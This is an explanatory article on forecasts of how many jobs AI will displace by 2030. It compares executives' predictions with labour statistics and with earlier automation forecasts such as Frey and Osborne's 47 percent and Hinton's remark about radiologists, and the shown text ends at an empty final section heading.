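# How many jobs AI will displace by 2030, and why predictions about office work are contested

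## What it means for AI to displace a job

AI displaces a worker when that worker loses a job because an AI system now does the work. This became a public worry after 2022, when chatbots, and later "agents" (AI programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), began to draft letters, write software and answer customers. Some AI company executives and investors predict that AI will do most office work within a few years. Banks, consultancies and academic economists mostly expect much smaller job losses by 2030.

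Forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and how firms will behave, and partly because they measure different things. One forecaster counts the tasks that AI could do, another counts people out of work, and both figures appear in headlines as "jobs lost". The estimates also apply to particular countries and periods. The most detailed data are American and may not apply to countries with different labour laws or industries.

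### Tasks, jobs and occupations

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic, defines a task as one type of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. It distinguishes a task from its instances, which are the individual occasions on which someone performs it. A law firm may give AI some of its contract reviews and keep people on the rest, so "AI does contract review" can be true while lawyers still review most contracts.

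A job is one person's bundle of tasks. An occupation, such as payroll clerk, is a category of jobs with similar bundles. AI can automate a task by doing it outright, or augment it by helping a person do it. Economists define an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI that way. Observed exposure counts only tasks for which people visibly use AI at work, measured as a share of task time. Adoption is how widely firms and workers use AI for the tasks it can do.

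The share of work that AI automates does not determine how many jobs are lost. If AI takes over tasks that fill three-tenths of the week for each of ten payroll clerks, it frees hours equal to three full-time positions. The firm might dismiss three clerks, keep all ten and have them check more records, or wait until three leave and not replace them. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher interviewed for a Goldman Sachs podcast on AI and jobs, expects most jobs to be partly automated, as in this example, rather than fully automated.

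### Displacement, net job loss and unemployment

Displacement is a gross figure that counts the people who lose jobs because AI does the work, without subtracting new jobs. Net job loss is jobs lost minus jobs created over the same period. If AI leads firms to cut 100 clerks and hire 80 technicians, displacement is 100 and the net loss is 20. The 80 technicians may be different people in another city, so many people can suffer hardship even when the net loss is small. Some of the new jobs consist of tasks for people that exist because of the technology, an effect economists call reinstatement.

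Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. A company that needs fewer analysts may stop replacing those who quit. This displaces no one in the strict sense, but it leaves fewer jobs for graduates and for workers hoping to change employer. Layoff counts miss these losses, which appear, if at all, as a fall in hiring or as a relative employment decline, meaning a fall in one group's employment compared with another's. A relative decline can happen while total employment rises. If jobs for older programmers grow by 5 percent and jobs for younger ones by 1 percent, employment of younger programmers has declined relative to that of older ones.

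Unemployment is a separate measure because it depends on what people do after a job ends. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report, gives the official definitions. People count as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for a job, and had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks. Those who expect to be recalled from a layoff need not have been looking. The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of that total. The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions and the armed forces.

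These definitions can leave workers displaced by AI out of the unemployment count in two ways. First, anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, so a dismissed accountant who picks up a few hours of tutoring is not counted as unemployed. In October 2026, 4.8 million Americans worked part time because they could not get full-time hours. Second, a person who stops looking for work leaves the labour force and is no longer included in the unemployment rate. That month, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job. If one million of the 7.1 million officially unemployed had stopped looking, the rate would have fallen from 4.1 to about 3.6 percent even if none of them had been hired.

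US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labour force had lost about 178,000 people in the month and 1 million over the year. The monthly figure is small for a survey of about 60,000 households, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a change in employment as statistically significant only if it reaches roughly 650,000. People also leave the labour force when they retire, study or move abroad, so the drop is not evidence about AI. But it shows why the unemployment rate alone is a poor test of displacement.

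### The American workforce and its ordinary turnover

In October 2026 the US labour force numbered 170.7 million people, of whom 163.6 million had work. The participation rate was 61.9 percent.

The number of office workers depends on which occupations are counted. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and administrative occupations, which made up 62.4 percent of U.S. employment in the 2025 Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual table gives nearly the same share, with 43.6 percent in management and professional work and 18.7 percent in sales and office work. Employment averaged 163.5 million in 2025, so this definition covers about 102 million people. It includes nurses, schoolteachers and shop assistants, who spend much of their day away from a desk, so "most office work" is a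 larger claim than "most work done at a computer".

U.S. workers change jobs constantly. *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports 5.4 million hires, 3.3 million quits, and 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in October 2026. In 2025, the Bureau counted 63.0 million hires and 62.8 million separations, which include every way of leaving an employer. Quits accounted for 38.0 million separations, layoffs and discharges for 21.2 million, and other departures, such as retirements, deaths, and transfers, for 3.5 million. These figures count events, so someone who loses two jobs in a year appears twice.

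Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs Research, uses lower figures of about 30 million jobs created and 29 million destroyed each year. These are compatible with the Bureau's figures because when a worker quits and the firm fills the same post, the Bureau records a separation and a hire, but no job is created or destroyed.

Office workers become unemployed less often than other workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate from survey records for 2010–19 that 0.84 percent of employed office workers became unemployed in an average month, against 1.84 percent of other workers. The unemployment rate is also lower for management and professional workers, at 2.5 percent against 4.3 percent for the whole labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

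### Fifteen million workers over ten years

Briggs expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers, or about 9 percent of the total, over a ten-year transition. If the pace were even, AI would displace 1.5 million workers a year, or 125,000 a month. At that pace, it would displace 6 million in the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030.

A loss of 1.5 million jobs in a year would equal about 7 percent of the layoffs and discharges in 2025. Those layoffs and discharges had risen by 1.2 million from the year before, so a normal year-to-year change is almost as large. The loss would also be hard to see in monthly data. It would average 125,000 jobs a month, barely above the smallest statistically significant monthly change in the Bureau's payroll survey, which is about 122,000. Losses on this scale would stand out only over several months, and only if new jobs did not offset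 them.

The comparison is a little too reassuring, though, because AI would not affect all workers equally. If the whole 1.5 million came from office work, it would be better to compare it with the number of office workers who ordinarily become unemployed, which is about 10 million a year at the 2010–19 rate. The increase would then be nearer 15 percent.

The effect of displacement on unemployment depends on how long people take to find their next job. At a steady pace of displacement, the number of extra unemployed people at any moment is the number displaced each month multiplied by the average months of search. If 125,000 people are displaced a month in a labour force of 170.7 million, each month of average search adds about 0.07 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

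| Average search before the next job | Extra people unemployed | Percentage points added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 375,000 | 0.2 |
| 6 months | 750,000 | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 1.5 million | 0.9 |
| 24 months | 3 million | 1.8 |
| No job found, search never abandoned | 15 million after ten years | 8.8 |

Displacing 15 million people could therefore change the unemployment rate too little to notice or triple it. Briggs expects the rate to rise by less than one point in any single year, and every row of the table is consistent with that. Even in the last row, where nobody finds work again, displacing 1.5 million people a year adds only about 0.9 points annually, but the rate rises by that amount every year for ten years. If people find work within a year, the rate rises once and levels off. Briggs's optimism rests on the belief that new jobs will absorb the displaced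 workers, which the yearly figure does not test.

Which row is realistic depends on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues calculate that about 22 percent of unemployed people found a job each month in 2010–19, which implies an average wait of four to five months if everyone's chances are equal. Searches have since been getting longer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), people unemployed in December had been looking for 28.1 weeks on average, up from 23.7 a year earlier, and the median had risen from 10.0 to 12.6 weeks. These figures are a rough guide to how long a newly displaced worker would need, because they measure searches still in progress and a minority of very long searches pulls up the average.

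A displaced office worker may need longer than usual to find a new job. In the 2010s, about four in five unemployed office workers who found a job found it in office work again. If AI is shrinking office work, there will be fewer of those jobs just as more people look for them. Displaced workers would also compete with everyone else who is looking. In October 2026 there were 7.7 million job openings for 7.1 million unemployed people, and another 1.5 million searchers would leave more people than openings. If each displaced worker searched for twelve months, losing the same 15 million positions over three years instead of ten would add 2.9 points to the unemployment rate instead of 0.9. Anyone who gave up looking would lower the measured rate without reducing the harm.

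### The five premises of mass displacement

Thompson describes AI's capabilities as only one of several steps that lead to a change in jobs. For AI to put a large part of the office workforce out of work by 2030, five things must all be true. Each is a matter of degree, so it helps to work through them with invented round numbers, starting from the 102 million office workers.

1. AI can do the work, to the standard the employer needs and with the information the task requires. Suppose this holds for tasks that fill half of all office hours. That is the equivalent of 51 million jobs.
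2. AI costs less than the worker. The cost includes tokens, the units of text in which providers meter and price AI use, and also the expense of connecting the system to a firm's records and checking what it produces. If AI is cheaper for four-fifths of those tasks, 41 million remain.
3. Firms adopt it by 2030. If they do so for half of the tasks where it pays, the figure is 20 million.
4. Firms use it to remove workers, and not to get more or better work from the people they have. If they do that half the time, 10 million people are displaced.
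5. Demand and new tasks do not re-employ those people in time. Cheaper services may sell in greater volume, and new kinds of work may appear, but a job that arrives in 2035 is no help to someone dismissed in 2028. If half of the displaced have found work by 2030, 5 million have not.

None of these shares is an estimate. If each share were nine-tenths instead, the same multiplication would leave 60 million people without work, so moderate disagreements about each premise can produce forecasts that differ more than tenfold.

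## The claim that AI will do most office work within a few years

The best-known predictions of mass displacement come from three people who build AI or invest in it: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Their predictions differ, though press reports tend to treat them as one. Suleyman was talking about tasks, and Khosla mainly about what AI will be able to do. Only Amodei put numbers on lost jobs and unemployment, and he has restated his forecast several times since.

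### Amodei's forecast, May 2025 to June 2026

Amodei made the forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025). In the reporters' paraphrase, AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei describes a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". That 20 percent could include people who have stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate excludes.

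The predicted rise in unemployment was due between May 2026 and May 2030. It had not happened by November 2026, when the rate was 4.0 percent, but three and a half years of that period remained.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. In a labour force of 170.7 million, 10 percent unemployment means about 17 million people, or 10 million more than in October 2026. Suppose a fifth of the 102 million office jobs are entry-level. Losing half of those would put about 10 million people out of work, just enough to reach 10 percent if none of them finds another job or gives up looking. Reaching 20 percent would take 27 million more unemployed people than in October 2026. Losing half of entry-level office jobs could produce that many only if more than half of all office jobs were entry-level. The top of the range therefore implies that experienced workers lose their jobs too, or that falling wages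 and spending cause a general recession.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the figure for entry-level jobs but not the one for unemployment. In it, he clarified that he had not meant AI was already displacing workers, and he agreed that it probably was not. He wrote in one place that AI could "displace" half of entry-level jobs, and in another that they are "disrupted". A disrupted job may only have changed, so if he meant "disrupted", the forecast could come true with few people out of work.

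Amodei sounded more hopeful at an Anthropic event in New York on 5 May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent, and that part will grow to fill their time. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause a "big disruption". These remarks changed his emphasis more than his argument, since his January essay had already described the same arrangement as a stage that farming passed through before machines took over nearly all the work.

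In June, Amodei was firmer than before about how long job losses might last, but he gave no number or deadline. *Policy on the AI Exponential* sees "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) "cannot say how much" displacement to expect. It proposes responses for three levels of disruption, including unemployment of about 5 percent and about 10 percent. The 10 percent level matches the low end of Amodei's 2025 range, but the framework does not estimate how likely it is.

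### Khosla and Suleyman on what AI will be able to do

Khosla made his prediction on a podcast in mid-2025. Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*, quotes him as saying that within five years, for any economically valuable job, "AI will be able to do 80% of it" and, after an omission, that "80% of all jobs can be done by an AI". Under the first claim, every job still needs a person for the remaining fifth, whereas under the second, AI could replace most workers. The headline makes a third claim, that AI *will replace* 80 percent of jobs by 2030, and this is the version that spread. It appears, for example, in a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026).

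In a March 2026 interview covered by Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, Khosla said that from about 2030, 80 percent of jobs "will be capable of being done by an AI", though in the same sentence he also put the share at two-thirds. He expects the jobs themselves to go. He estimates that labour accounts for $15 trillion of US output, and he thinks most of that will disappear. But he expects the 2030s to be the chaotic decade, and in 2025 he predicted that the need to work would end in 2040, so much of the displacement he expects comes after 2030. His claim is also wider than office work, because it includes farm and factory work done by robots.

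Suleyman set the shortest deadline. In a Financial Times interview that Futurism dates to February 11, 2026, he discussed the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which would be between February and August 2027. Fortune (2026) turned this claim about tasks into one about jobs, saying that people with law and business degrees would be "out of luck" in 18 months.

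Four months later, on a podcast from the technology site The Verge, Suleyman objected to that reading and pointed out that he had said "tasks", according to CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar*. Some outlets then reported the correction as a retreat. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* presents him as taking back a prediction that AI would replace office workers, but he did not make that prediction in the quoted sentence from February. His claim about tasks is still bold, and these reports don't show him withdrawing it.

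### What would settle each prediction

| Prediction | Subject | Deadline | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Office tasks | February to August 2027 | AI does most computer-based tasks in the jobs he named, to a professional standard and without help | In August 2027 people still have to do or redo most of them |
| Khosla, July 2025 and March 2026 | Capability | About 2030 | AI can do about 80 percent of the work in most jobs, whether or not anyone uses it | Tests on a wide range of jobs give a much lower share |
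| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level office jobs | May 2030 | Half of these jobs have gone, mainly because of AI | Their number is close to that of 2025, or fell for other reasons |
| Amodei, May 2025 | US unemployment | May 2030 | The rate reaches 10 percent, mainly because of AI | The rate stays well below 10 percent |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Lasting job loss | None | Displaced workers stay without work for years | No date settles it |

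Suleyman's phrase "fully automated" could mean that AI can do the tasks unaided, or that firms have actually handed them over. The second meaning requires wide adoption by August 2027, which is much harder to achieve. Khosla's prediction is about what AI can do, so it could prove right even in a year of full employment, and employment figures can't directly confirm or refute it.

Amodei's forecast has a different weakness. He said the outcome "could" happen but gave no probability, so unemployment of 5 percent in May 2030 would not prove that the outcome was never likely. A reader can fairly treat the forecast as wrong if neither figure comes close by then, but cannot score it precisely.

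### The argument for fast displacement

Amodei's January essay is the fullest statement of the case. In *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, condenses the view, which is not his own, into three premises: AI will soon be able to do most tasks in most office professions, employers will adopt it quickly, and new jobs will not make up for the losses.

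The argument that AI will be capable of most office work relies on scaling laws, the pattern that AI systems improve predictably on nearly every measured mental skill as developers add computing power and training. Amodei says that models could barely write a line of code a few years ago and now write much of the code at Anthropic. Because that code goes into building the next models, he expects progress to speed up. He thinks there is a very strong chance that, within a few years, AI will be more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to do anything a person can do at a computer, and running in millions of copies.

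Recent forecasts support him on this point. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65 percent. Their main evidence is narrow, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only even odds of such an AI researcher before 2029, so the dates can change a lot in one revision. The forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, which is weak evidence of what employers will do.

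AI agents affect jobs more when they can finish longer pieces of work. An assistant that handles twenty minutes of work at a time needs someone to divide up the job, check each piece and join the pieces together, while an agent that can take on a week's work needs much less of this and begins to compete with the worker. In the January essay, Amodei cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that one of Anthropic's models could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But agents have advanced furthest in software, and at a 50 percent success rate someone still has to find and repair the failures.

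The premise that companies will adopt AI rests on cost and competition. AI systems work around the clock, and employers pay no health insurance or payroll tax for them. Tawil notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. A law firm could keep its partners and hire fewer juniors. Amodei concedes that some companies will take years to adopt AI, and says this is why he allows up to five years for the effect on entry-level jobs, though he expects the technology sooner. But he thinks start-ups will either help slower companies adopt it or take their customers.

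Even rapid automation would not produce lasting unemployment if people could move to other work, as they have before. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Machines first made farmers more productive, then did more of each job, and finally did almost all of it. The workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei accepts this history and gives four reasons why it may not repeat with AI.

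- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, which leaves workers less time to retrain.
- It has a wider range. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law calls for similar general abilities, so someone who loses a job in one field could normally try another. AI may close all three at once.
- It seems to improve from the bottom of the ability scale upwards. It would then displace people of lower ability in many occupations, and ability is harder to change than training.
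- It fills its own gaps. A machine that makes widgets may still need a person to load it, and as output grows that small job can employ many people. AI companies look for what their models do badly and train the next version on it.

Amodei says that speed makes the transition more painful but does not prevent an eventual recovery. The case for *lasting* job loss depends mostly on range and gap-filling, which together mean that AI could also do the new tasks its spread creates. AI would then be, in his phrase, "a general labor substitute for humans". This is the most important claim in the argument and has the least evidence, because most of those new tasks do not exist yet.

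*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) makes the same distinction between two scenarios. In one, society's main problem is moving people from old work to new work while the skills in demand change quickly. In the other, machines do expert work better and more cheaply than people, and human expertise loses its economic value. Retraining can help a great deal in the first scenario but very little in the second.

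### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts the main positions into three camps. The alarmed, in which he includes Amodei, Suleyman and the economist Anton Korinek, believe that AI will replace a large part of office labour over roughly the next decade. The patient expect the same kind of change to take several decades. The excited expect AI to create more work than it removes. The camps disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs.

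Tawil says the alarmed camp's answer to the first question is within five to ten years. This camp also expects demand for labour to collapse across significant parts of the economy within a few years. Large-scale displacement by 2030 therefore fits its view, though someone who expects reliable AI only in the early 2030s would also belong to it.

Those who expect slower change include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They expect AI to keep failing at long, complex work for at least another decade, and to make errors that force people to check everything. A system that is right 99 percent of the time may still need a person to read all of its output if nobody can tell which 1 percent is wrong. They also expect firms to need years to connect AI to old software, redesign jobs and settle who is liable for mistakes. Martha Gimbel,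 who directs the Budget Lab at Yale University, told The New York Times that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after digital ones became possible. Progress in 2026 has weakened the expectation about long, complex work more than the other two.

Amodei answers that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". This is a poor defence of a forecast with a deadline, because a delay of three or four years would make "half of entry-level jobs by 2030" wrong. It may be a good answer to someone who thinks AI will never displace many workers.

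Among those excited about AI, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan think markets will produce new jobs by themselves. The economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think new jobs could appear if firms and governments steer AI towards helping workers. Both pairs point to the same sources of jobs: human tasks that AI makes more valuable, savings that customers spend elsewhere, and new kinds of business.

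Amodei considers where people might still find work. Physical jobs may offer some protection, but he expects AI to speed up robotics. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, and mentions that his sister found Anthropic's Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy, though he does not claim that this one case settles the matter. Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to do. He answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a small cost of trading with that person could outweigh the gain. People might also find work only at very low wages, which would not show up in unemployment figures.

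### The interests of people who sell AI

All three forecasters gain if businesses believe them. Khosla's firm was OpenAI's first institutional investor, investing $50 million at a $1 billion valuation. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Anthropic sells the kind of system that Amodei says could replace junior staff. Fortune (2026) called his January essay as much a "marketing message" as a prophecy, but added that this did not make him insincere.

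Their interests do not all favour the same forecast. In the 2025 interview, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from their models and remarked that it was not in his own economic interest. When Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026, Lichtenberg suggested that either the evidence had changed his mind or alarming forecasts had begun to hurt Anthropic during its lawsuit with the Pentagon. Commercial motives could explain both the warning and the reassurance, so they do not help much in choosing between them. Investors with money in AI also disagree, with Khosla expecting most paid work to disappear and Andreessen expecting record job growth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US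 labour market so far.

A commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim, especially one that rests on information only the company holds, such as how much AI speeds up the company's research, but it does not show that the claim is false. Employment records and tests of AI on real work can support or contradict Amodei's claim regardless of what he stands to gain.

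## Earlier predictions of mass automation and how they turned out

The dates in Amodei's and Khosla's predictions are still years away, but older predictions of the same kind have had time to come true or fail. In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2020, the World Economic Forum forecast that machines would displace 85 million jobs by 2025.

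### Where the 47 percent came from

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which occupations computers and robots could take over. They had data on 702 occupations from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves, and began by labelling the 70 they felt most sure about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each task list and gave the occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do every task, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations labelled 1.

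To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a rule that linked an occupation's characteristics to its label. They expected three kinds of work to hold machines back for another decade or two: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on social skill. Nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, stood in for these. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings went with the ones and zeros. It then gave every occupation a score, *f*, and turned the score into a probability:

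P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

"The Future of Employment" (2013) classed an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was at least 0.7. These occupations employed 47 percent of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people.

The share of jobs that Frey and Osborne counted as at high risk of automation depends on their choice of 0.7 as the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share with other cut-offs and got 64 percent at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9. They also doubt the labels used to train the model. The group that labelled the occupations marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting what the accounts mean. The group also assumed that the data were available, but collecting the data is a large part of many office jobs. The model reproduced the labels well when Frey and Osborne hid half of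 them from it, but this only tests whether the labels were consistent, and they could have been consistently wrong.

Frey and Osborne described the 47 percent as jobs that machines could potentially do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, because cheap labour, regulation and public resistance could slow automation. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they called high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

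Many readers took the 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses, much as headlines later treated Khosla's claim about capability. The American think tank ITIF (2022) described the figure as a claim that 47 percent of jobs "will be destroyed", and answered that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. That growth refutes the forecast, but it is little evidence against the original claim, which was about how many jobs could be automated.

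A better objection is that people with the same job title do different tasks. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) estimated the risk for individual workers from the tasks they reported doing. The working paper, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, put the average share of automatable jobs in 21 countries at 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

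Coelli and Borland think most of the gap between the 9 percent and 47 percent estimates comes from the survey data. The survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which hides large differences between the occupations in each group. The true share could be well above 9 percent even if 47 percent is far too high.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Employment data can at least show whether occupations with high risk scores did worse than others. Coelli and Borland checked Frey and Osborne's scores against American employment from 2013 to 2018. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, did the same for 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) used its own risk scores to compare the riskier half of occupations with the safer half.

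| Comparison | Riskier occupations | Safer occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, US, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% |
| OECD, 21 countries, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues, US, 2019–24 | −3% | +8% |

Occupations rated riskier did worse in each comparison, so the scores are somewhat informative. But employment in those occupations fell only in the last comparison, which spans the pandemic and covers a small, unusual set of occupations. Broady and colleagues also averaged the occupations without weighting them by size, so fashion models, whose numbers rose 131 percent, count as much as any large occupation. Without fashion models, the 36 high-risk occupations lost about 6 percent on average, the same as the 18 in the middle band. In the earlier comparison, the gap between the groups could be chance. Across the full range, higher scores did predict slower growth, but most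 of that link disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether the work was routine, a much older and simpler way of sorting jobs.

Between 2019 and 2024, the number of telemarketers in the United States fell by 51 percent and the number of switchboard operators by 47 percent. Frey and Osborne had given both occupations a probability of automation above 95 percent, though automation was not necessarily the cause of the declines. They also gave personal care aides a high probability, but the number of aides nearly doubled in the five years to 2018, to over 2 million.

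The scores also understated some risks. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90 percent probability of automation and writers 4 percent. They thought a computer would struggle to make a subtle joke. By 2024, Broady and colleagues report, people in an experiment rated ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones, and writing and editing are now among the tasks for which people use Microsoft's Copilot most successfully. Even so, employment grew at similar rates in both occupations from 2019 to 2024, by 5 percent for roofers and 4 percent for writers.

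### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists, then added, "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. That put the date between 2021 and 2026. Gans, an economist who was in the room, writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that the prediction about reading scans was within Hinton's expertise, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on much that was outside it.

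AI quickly learned to read some scans very well. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them detect one condition in one type of image, and a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital not included in its training data. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software, did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers.

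AI tools for radiology have kept improving. In September 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) described systems that measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and in some cases draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu worries that a trainee who leaves a task to the machine may never learn to notice when it is wrong.

Meanwhile, the number of active American radiologists rose by about 10 percent in ten years, according to an economist's estimate reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and in May 2026 a recruiting site listed 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa, using a different source, puts average pay in 2025 lower, at $520,000, but that is still 48 percent above the 2015 level.

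*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) compares Hinton's advice with a shortage of 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. This comparison needs care because the shortage is of technologists, who operate the scanners, while Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results.

Radiologists kept their jobs for several reasons. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software made alone. Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. But that share varies a lot. A former radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez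 about reading 150 to 200 imaging studies every night shift, and a job like that is much easier to automate.

Demand for scans also grew. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Mousa notes, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans within a year, and none lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans because results came back faster. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

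In May 2025 Hinton conceded that his prediction about radiologists was partly wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and AI together to do most readings. The direction may yet prove right for some radiologists, though AI could affect their pay before it affects their numbers. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the breast radiologist Wendie Berg suggested that AI reading scans on its own, combined with pay based on the volume of work, could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" for breast specialists.

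The 2016 remark was bad career advice, though, because a doctor who began the five or six years of radiology training that year finished during a shortage of radiologists.

### Eighty-five million jobs by 2025

In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, the World Economic Forum used a survey of employers' plans to estimate that by 2025 a shift of work from people to machines might displace 85 million jobs in 26 economies, while 97 million new roles might appear. Although 2025 has passed, nobody can say whether the forecast was right.

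No statistical agency counts jobs lost because a machine took over the work. Firms rarely know the number themselves, since a post may go unfilled after a reorganisation partly because of software, partly because of a weak year and partly because of a new manager. "New roles" are no easier to count, because a firm can create one by changing a job title. Total employment does not help either, because population growth or the recovery from the pandemic could change it by far more than the net gain of 12 million jobs that the forecast implied across 26 economies.

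The Forum's gross figure of 85 million displaced jobs, spread evenly over five years, comes to 17 million a year, fewer than the layoffs and discharges in the United States alone in 2025. Official statistics would not clearly show whether the true number was half the forecast or twice it. The closest thing to a test would be to compare the surveyed firms' staffing with what they had planned. The Forum's newer forecast, for 2030, will be just as hard to check.

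### Why a correct prediction about AI can still be wrong about jobs

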